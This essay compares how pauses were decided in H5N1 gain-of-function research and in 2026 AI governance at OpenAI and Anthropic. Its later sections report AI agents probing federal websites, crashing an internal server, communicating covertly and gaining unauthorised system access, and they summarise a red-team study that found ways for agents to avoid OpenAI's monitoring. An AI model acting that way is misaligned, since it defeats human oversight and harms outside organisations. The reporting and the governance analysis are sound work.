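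Osterholm thought officials had influenced the result in other ways. In a letter to NIH that leaked in April, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves. He also said that nobody from front-line H5N1 control had spoken about whether publication would help, and that the security briefing was close to useless. Fouchier had told the meeting about another unpublished result, so Osterholm expected the argument to start again with the next paper.

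Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected the charge in a reply summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented people who do surveillance, and that Osterholm had presented some of the evidence he called missing. On disinterested experts, she wrote that the board's own members were chosen for their impartiality, and that many of them had told her the security briefing was thorough.

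Patterson shows that Osterholm had a chance to object. But members got the agenda only eight days before the meeting, which left little time to find new witnesses. A member who has to supply the missing evidence himself also becomes both advocate and judge. Neither letter shows that other speakers would have changed any votes. The underlying problem was that NIH had funded the research, supported the board and planned the meeting, so even a fair agenda was open to suspicion. NIH could have avoided much of this by asking members on each side to name some of the witnesses.

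### What an advisory vote can do

NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the board's first recommendations "non-binding", yet *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back for months. After the March vote, the health secretary and Collins had to decide the US government's position. Collins announced that both accepted the advice in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work and had looked into using export controls to block publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May, and Fouchier's followed in *Science*.

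The board's advice had the most effect when people could follow it by doing nothing, as editors could by waiting. But the November plan also needed someone to build a secure way to share the details with scientists who needed them, and no one managed to. An advisory board that recommends a new system should first find out who would build it and how long that would take. Otherwise officials may later tell the board, as they did here, that its preferred option doesn't exist.

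### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for 60 days. The Geneva meeting extended the moratorium without setting an end date. Keiji Fukuda, a WHO official, hoped that everything could be done "in a matter of months". The original 60 days ran out at about the time of the NSABB's vote, but the researchers did not resume work, so that Dutch and US officials could review how secure the laboratories needed to be.

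The moratorium ended in January 2013. The US government published new rules for this kind of research on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The pause gave officials time to review safety, and the Dutch government decided that its existing requirements were strict enough. But the researchers had both started the moratorium and decided when to end it, so people who distrusted them had little reason to be reassured.

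The argument returned in 2014 after accidents involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at leading US laboratories. In July, 18 scientists and other experts issued a joint statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens in American laboratories averaged more than two a week, and that new flu strains, once established in people, had historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer experiments.

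A rival group, Scientists for Science, was confident that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely. Its supporters included Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. The group wrote that benefits are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes risk-benefit analyses "difficult to assess accurately".

In their statements, the two groups disagreed about both the size of the risk and whether it could be assessed accurately. The Cambridge group put the burden of proof on the researchers and said what would meet it. Scientists for Science doubted that anyone could produce such proof reliably. A risk-benefit assessment was therefore never a neutral way to settle the argument, because one side had asked for it and the other had said in advance that it could not be accurate.

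Some members of the Cambridge group also had an ethical objection that no estimate of benefits would easily answer. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) apply the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial. They argue that only a humanitarian benefit can justify experiments that put human lives at risk, and they extend this requirement to everyone an escaped virus might reach, including people outside the laboratory who have not agreed to take part.

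The two camps overlapped. Osterholm and Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, signed the Cambridge statement. So did Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the NSABB who had favoured publishing both papers. He then signed the Scientists for Science statement too. In a letter in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments*, Imperiale and a co-author explained that they saw important benefits in the work, worried about its safety, and mainly supported the call for discussion that both groups had made. Neither writer wanted a moratorium. A board that counted signatures would have counted Imperiale on both sides and wrongly concluded from his Cambridge signature that he wanted a pause.

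### The risk assessment

On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department announced a review of gain-of-function research and a pause in new federal funding for such research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. After a symposium that December, NIH let five flu and MERS studies resume, according to CIDRAP News' *Experts air concerns about federal gain-of-function review*.

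The NSABB advised on the design of a risk and benefit assessment, and NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to carry it out. NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, as NSABB (2016) records. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the firm's work to the board after an eight-month study. It had three parts:

- a quantitative assessment of accidents, such as a laboratory infection that spreads;
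- a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate threats, such as theft or misuse;
- an assessment of the benefits.

Because only the first part was fully quantitative, the board couldn't subtract the risks from the benefits to get a net figure. The accident figures also left out how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic, which the camps badly wanted to know. Gryphon lacked the data to estimate this, so it estimated instead how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than the natural virus it came from.

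A ratio of risks could not settle the dispute. Suppose, for example, that everyone accepts that work on an enhanced virus is ten times as risky as work on the natural one. Camp A puts the risk from the natural virus at 0.01%, so it puts the risk from the enhanced one at 0.1% and wants to proceed. Camp B puts the risk from the natural virus at 1%, so it gets 10% for the enhanced one and wants to delay. Both camps fully accept the assessment, but their risk estimates still differ by a factor of 100.

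A ratio is more useful for deciding which experiments to worry about. If one experiment raises the risk tenfold and another hardly changes it, both camps should examine the first more closely. In May 2016 the NSABB made a similar distinction, concluding that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. This was progress, because participants in the dispute had often treated the whole field as one thing.

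Critics still had many objections. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covered only the accident chapter. It reworked the analysis largely from Gryphon's own numbers. Relman and Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also signed the Cambridge statement, complained that too narrow a range of people had taken part in the review and that the public might get no further say. A better estimate would not have answered either complaint, because both were about the process.

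Researchers who defended the experiments had a different reason for doubt. Scientists for Science argued that benefits are unpredictable. If so, any list of present benefits is too short. That is fair, but it proves little about a particular experiment, because harms can be unpredictable too and safer experiments also produce unexpected benefits. To justify a riskier experiment, its supporters would have to explain why its unexpected results are likely to be better than those of a safer one.

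Researchers could have collected some of the missing data, for example by measuring how often people make particular mistakes in high-containment laboratories. The several-year pause was a good opportunity to do this, and both camps could have used the results. The government instead asked for an assessment based on existing data.

### No agreed limit on risk

Even with perfect data, the board would have had a problem, because nobody had decided how much risk was too much. NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) lists the questions members were to discuss after Gryphon's talk. They covered the assessment's strengths and limits, which studies were of most concern, and whether the assessment overstated or understated any risks or benefits, but not what level of risk would be acceptable.

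If a board sets the standard after seeing the estimate, each camp can choose a standard that gives the answer it already wanted. The board would do better to agree on the standard first, check that an assessor can measure it, and only then pay for the measurement. If an assessor can supply only a ratio, the standard might be that no funded experiment may be more than five times as risky as work on the natural virus. Someone who considers work on the natural virus too dangerous would object, but would have to do so before seeing which experiments passed.

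The Cambridge group had also suggested preferring a safer experiment wherever one would do, a standard that needs no absolute probability. In December 2017 the health department adopted a review framework that included a similar standard, and NIH lifted the funding pause. The framework required department reviewers to find that no safer method would work equally well and that the benefits justified the risks before NIH could fund a proposal likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

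"Justified" had no fixed meaning, so reviewers had to decide case by case what risk was worth taking. This allowed research to restart without agreement on the underlying question, which is often the best a government can do, but it made confidence in the system depend on trust in the reviewers.

The Covid pandemic reduced that confidence. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Gerald Parker told a Senate committee that the possibility of a research accident had reignited the older debate (Parker, 2024). US money had supported work on bat viruses in Wuhan, though those viruses were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic.

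In May 2024 the White House released a policy that covered a wider range of experiments than the old rules, but was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped lead the Cambridge group, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old rules, but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). For a while it seemed possible that a long-standing critic and most researchers could accept the same rules.

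The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order directed agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Meanwhile, agencies suspended work that might fall into that category. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful, low-risk studies.

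### The ban of July 2026

The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two tests and no longer relies on a list of pathogens (United States Government, 2026). First, the research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both tests. If a project might meet both, agencies may fund it only after a new review body advises that it doesn't.

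Supporters say the 2026 policy ends years of confusion. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, argues that it replaces several complicated and subjective policies with one clear standard, and that a public-facing review body will restore trust. Its central claim is that some research should never happen because its benefits can't outweigh its risks. VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, a government editorial, adds that scientific progress must not compromise public safety. This position is as much moral as scientific, and a government is entitled to take it. Officials also point out that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

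Many microbiologists think the ban will make the country less safe. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the ban's categories are so broad that it will hinder work against infectious diseases. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP News that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

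Lipsitch again takes a middle position. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His assessment is worrying because he has wanted tighter rules for over a decade.

The policy's wording supports him. Under the policy, an experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it "highly unlikely". Experts can mean very different probabilities by words like these, so two honest reviewers could easily reach opposite decisions. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh a project's medical benefits against the possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban. The tuberculosis projects may be allowed to resume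 if reviewers give real weight to those benefits. Supporters and opponents are partly arguing about a rule whose meaning officials have not yet decided.

The penalties encourage researchers to declare anything doubtful. A scientist who fails to report dangerous research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, while the new body should usually review a declared project within 90 days. If time were all that mattered, she should declare a project whenever she saw more than about a 5% chance of the full penalty. A careful regulator might want that, but it works only if the reviews are quick, and a declared project can't proceed until the review body exists.

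The body will also have a familiar weakness, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up and it will only make recommendations to them. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and it must publish a yearly report, which are improvements on 2012. But a funding agency can still decide which questions and evidence reach the reviewers first. The policy also doesn't give the reviewers a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

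### How three pauses ended

Each of the three pauses since 2012 began with some idea of how it would end, but none had a binding end date.

| Pause | Who started it | Expected end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 transmission studies, January 2012 | The researchers | 60 days | They extended it, then ended it after a year |
| Federal funding for flu, SARS and MERS studies, October 2014 | The White House and health department | When the government finished its review | It lasted 38 months, including 19 after the NSABB's final advice |
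| Possible "dangerous" research, May 2025 | The president | New policy within 120 days | The policy took 441 days, and the suspension outlasted it |

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on how long it lasts. In the numerical example, a year's delay loses 1 unit, so a 120-day pause loses about 0.33 units and a 441-day pause about 1.2. If a pause halves the risk regardless of its length, the shorter one is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 1.3%, and the longer one only when it is above 4.8%. For a board that believed the risk was 3%, the promised 120-day pause would have been worthwhile, but the pause would no longer have been worthwhile if the board had known it would last 441 days.

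Ending the current suspension depends entirely on officials. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance for institutions by 17 November, though elsewhere the same policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, or until mid-January 2027. By early December there had been no public sign of the body or the guidance.

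If officials miss these dates, the suspension continues. That suits people who want the research stopped and leaves the others with no review body to appeal to. The order could have named a fallback, such as having an existing panel start reviewing the suspended projects one at a time after 120 days, beginning with those that even strict critics consider low-risk. Both camps could have accepted that in May 2025, before either knew how late the rules would be.

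## Whether those who pay for stopping can judge fairly

NIH funded the bird flu experiments and also planned the meeting that reviewed them. AI companies have the same conflict, with far more money at stake. When directors stop a training run, their company loses sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

In the numerical example, a year's delay loses 1 unit and halves the chance of a catastrophe that loses 50, so a board should delay if the initial chance is above 4%. Suppose a company bears half the loss from a delay but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If its directors count only the company's losses, a delay loses 0.5 units and saves 2.5 units times the initial chance of catastrophe. They will delay only if that chance is above 20%, so they would proceed even if they fully accepted camp B's estimate of 10%.

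Outsiders can have the opposite bias. A government assessor might take much of the blame for a catastrophe but bear little of the loss from a delay.

| Whose losses count | Share of the loss from delay | Share of the loss from catastrophe | Delay if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | All | All | 4% |
| The company's | Half | A tenth | 20% |
| The assessor's | A tenth | Half | 0.8% |

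The shares are invented, and many directors and officials care about more than their own losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body meant to ensure this.

### What OpenAI's committee can do

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds OpenAI's models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

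The memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions that affect safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk limits. The memorandum doesn't say whether the committee can halt a training run. It probably can, since it oversees model development as well as release, but it would be better to settle this before an emergency.

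On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In theory, this removes the company's financial bias, but the rule is more likely to change the reasons directors give than the decisions they reach. A director who thinks a less careful rival would overtake OpenAI during a pause can still vote to proceed for the sake of the mission, and the company will profit from that vote too.

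OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, gives management more control than the memorandum does. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions about releasing a model, including which remaining risks to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management appoints its members and can decide without the group. The committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

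The two documents imply different defaults, because a release waits for the committee's agreement under an approval right but goes ahead under a right of reversal unless somebody objects. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the approval right, so outsiders can't tell which default applies in practice.

Kolter has given some evidence that the committee has influence. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomes this testimony but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

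The group also doubts that the committee is independent enough. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring, a deadline then about a month away. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and there was no public sign that they had any staff to help oversee the company.

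### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over any particular model, but its members are further removed from the business. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees, and its special class of shares lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The trustees also choose their own successors, and in October they added the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

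The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority. By October 2026 the board had seven seats. A pseudonymous forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists who filled them:

- common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president;
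- preferred shareholders elected one director;
- the trust elected three directors and had a fourth seat to fill.

The vacancy mattered because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, he would have decided. The trust could have won that vote by filling its own empty seat. These numbers may have changed when Anthropic listed its shares in November, since loops expected the company to revise its charter again to give the founders special voting rights.

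None of these accounts mentions a power for the trustees to stop a training run or a release directly. The trustees select directors, can replace the ones they elected, and advise the board and management. These powers could change a company's policy over several months, but they are a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. The trust agreement isn't public, but loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, shareholders who lose money from a delay could remove the body that insisted on it.

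OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper for disputes about one model, while Anthropic's better addresses the worry that directors are too close to the business. A company could combine them by giving trustees who own no shares the power to delay a specific release.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law governs the directors of both companies, and courts applying it look more at how directors decide than at what they decide. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Someone who sues has to overcome that presumption before a judge will consider whether the decision was sensible. Delaware's statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they chose with reasonable care.

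When qualified experts disagree, directors can follow either side, as long as they inform themselves first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state later allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

Directors also have a duty of oversight. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, they have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they may not ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. By the same reasoning, directors of an AI company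 take a bigger legal risk if they have no way to find out that agents are escaping from test systems than if they hear both camps and choose badly.

These rules do little to correct the company's bias. Shareholders usually bring such suits on the company's behalf, so harm to outsiders counts mainly if it also damages the company. Courts treat a director as biased if she has a personal interest in a deal, such as owning the supplier, but they normally see her wanting the company's shares to rise as a reason to trust her.

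OpenAI's company and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement could approve it. A decision to pause or to proceed would usually meet this standard.

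The public can't sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can, or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. By listing, Anthropic greatly increased the number of people who could sue its directors over its mission, though they are all investors and could equally complain of too much caution. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, so they don't do this balancing, and California's attorney general can ask a court to enforce the memorandum.

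### The pauses and delays of 2026

The companies did slow down several times in 2026, so commercial pressure doesn't always win.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Condition for going on | Board role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the Astra model had critical hacking ability | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place | None mentioned |
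| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Safety concerns | No end date reported | The model meets OpenAI's "bar" | None reported |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its best models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | None reported |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining (announced 30 November) | Work on safety and security | November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | None reported |
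| Anthropic waits before using new models in research (announced 30 November) | Training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days each time | The time passes | None reported |

In each case, the decision-maker on record is the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated would have made its decisions, but the company did not name anyone. OpenAI did not mention a board or committee when it announced the August pause, or in *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why it restarted the largest run and considered Astra safe enough to release. The committee was to oversee OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but its part in the pause is unknown. Directors may well have discussed all five decisions, but the public can't tell whether they changed anything.

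The September pause shows how little outsiders can learn while a pause is under way. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the pause began on 20 September and was triggered instead by the research model's internet access. By then training had resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

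CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a finished model is a more convincing sacrifice than pausing an experiment, because the company has already paid to build it. But OpenAI set the bar itself, and nobody outside the company could check how far short the model fell.

*Path to Astra* gives test results for the earlier Astra model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, an older model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In one set of tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for the older model. These measurements are relevant and the improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as good enough. The results would be much more persuasive if an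 outside evaluator had set the passing score beforehand.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it was postponing its own training. It may have learned something in between, or its safeguards may have been less complete than it thought. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation.

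Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By that standard, OpenAI's pauses were better designed than Anthropic's 14-day wait, though outsiders can check a fixed wait more easily.

### Did commercial pressure affect safety decisions?

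There is fairly direct evidence that pressure to release models on time affected judgments about security at OpenAI before the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months earlier to warn that security was inadequate. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models would come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

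Other failures look more like misjudgement. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. A company with no commercial motive could have made the same mistakes, but at each point the people deciding treated continuing as the default.

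Staff changes are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Several senior safety staff did leave during the summer, but people leave for many reasons.

The later pauses count in the company's favour. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and was preparing to list its shares, yet it delayed its most valuable research and paid for monitoring. The attack may have changed how its managers weigh the risks, but it may also have changed their commercial interest, because another attack could scare away customers and investors. Fear of scandal can make a company careful about accidents that people would notice, but it gives the company much less reason to worry about a danger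 that has not yet appeared.

Share prices offer only weak evidence. OpenAI isn't listed, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the November listing, according to Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December, four days after Anthropic announced its delays, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors evidently did not regard a two-month postponement as a disaster. But new shares move for many reasons, and a year's delay would test investors far more.

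*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. "Many" could mean a small minority of thousands of employees. A board could find out how common this view is by surveying employees anonymously before each major release and asking for probabilities and reasons.

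### Three dismissals

Directors depend on employees to tell them when managers are wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

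The researchers gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, all three acted within the company's norms:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, and followed policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on;
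- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents;
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked for the access to end, and accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had not removed it. She reported this within minutes.

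They also deny leaking information to the press about a new model design.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about secrets, particularly when stolen secrets could be used to build dangerous models, and employees can break an unclear rule in good faith. Outsiders cannot settle what happened because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation.

Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the dismissals could discourage others. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR are allowed are safest having fewer of them. The three researchers say that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but that helps only those who trust the channel. To protect the channel, the committee could have a lawyer who reports to it, not to management, review any safety researcher's dismissal before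 it takes effect. That would also protect the company from a false accusation of retaliation.

### Evaluators and auditors

The most modest remedy is to let outsiders watch. In their letter, the researchers say that on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. They urge OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw that promise.

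Outside evaluators have already found problems that insiders missed or tolerated. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes how two researchers with good access tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

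The company grants the access, which weakens this arrangement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, says only that the company "may" consult outside experts. An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften criticism. A contract could reduce the problem by fixing the length and scope of access in advance and letting evaluators report directly to the committee or trust.

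Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. The companies will presumably pay the auditors too. An auditor can still be useful under those conditions, as financial auditors often are, but the committee or trust should hire and dismiss the auditor so that managers can't replace one they find too strict.

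### A government veto, or an agreement between rivals

Neither evaluators nor these auditors can stop a release. Amodei's proposed law would give a government agency more power, including authority to extend a waiting period. An official with no stake in the company could stop the release of a dangerous model even if every director wanted it, and could apply the same rule to the company's American competitors.

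Governments can already exert pressure without such a law. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models in June after a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity. Informal pressure is quick, but a company can't easily appeal against it, and officials may use it for reasons unrelated to safety. A formal power would be fairer if the law required published reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal.

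Laws that only enforce a company's own promises can backfire, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and that this framework is weaker than the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that the older one sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. That may be true, but the incentive to promise less remains. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting the minimum requirements itself.

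Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, so that none loses ground by stopping alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rivals at a staff meeting in September. Such an agreement would be risky because US antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell with great suspicion. A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though they argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

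The risk has already led to a lawsuit, which chatbot subscribers filed against four AI companies a week after Siddiqui's report. They claimed that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

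Companies would face less legal risk if they shared test methods and accident reports but each decided separately what to do. That would not stop one of them from moving faster than the others. If the aim is to make every company wait, a law requiring it carries less legal risk than a private agreement, and it also binds companies that would have refused to sign.

### The case for leaving the decision to insiders

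Insiders can reasonably object to all of these remedies. They know how a model was trained, which tests it nearly failed and what the engineers are worried about. A regulator would learn most of this from the company and might take months to understand it. Insiders can also act fast. No outside panel could meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its teams to dismiss a serious alert.

The Hugging Face attack weakens the first point, since OpenAI's staff had the relevant evidence for weeks and misread it. But it doesn't show that outsiders would have read it correctly, because none had been watching. METR's later success suggests that a mixed arrangement would work better, in which staff can stop work immediately and someone outside the company helps decide whether to restart it.

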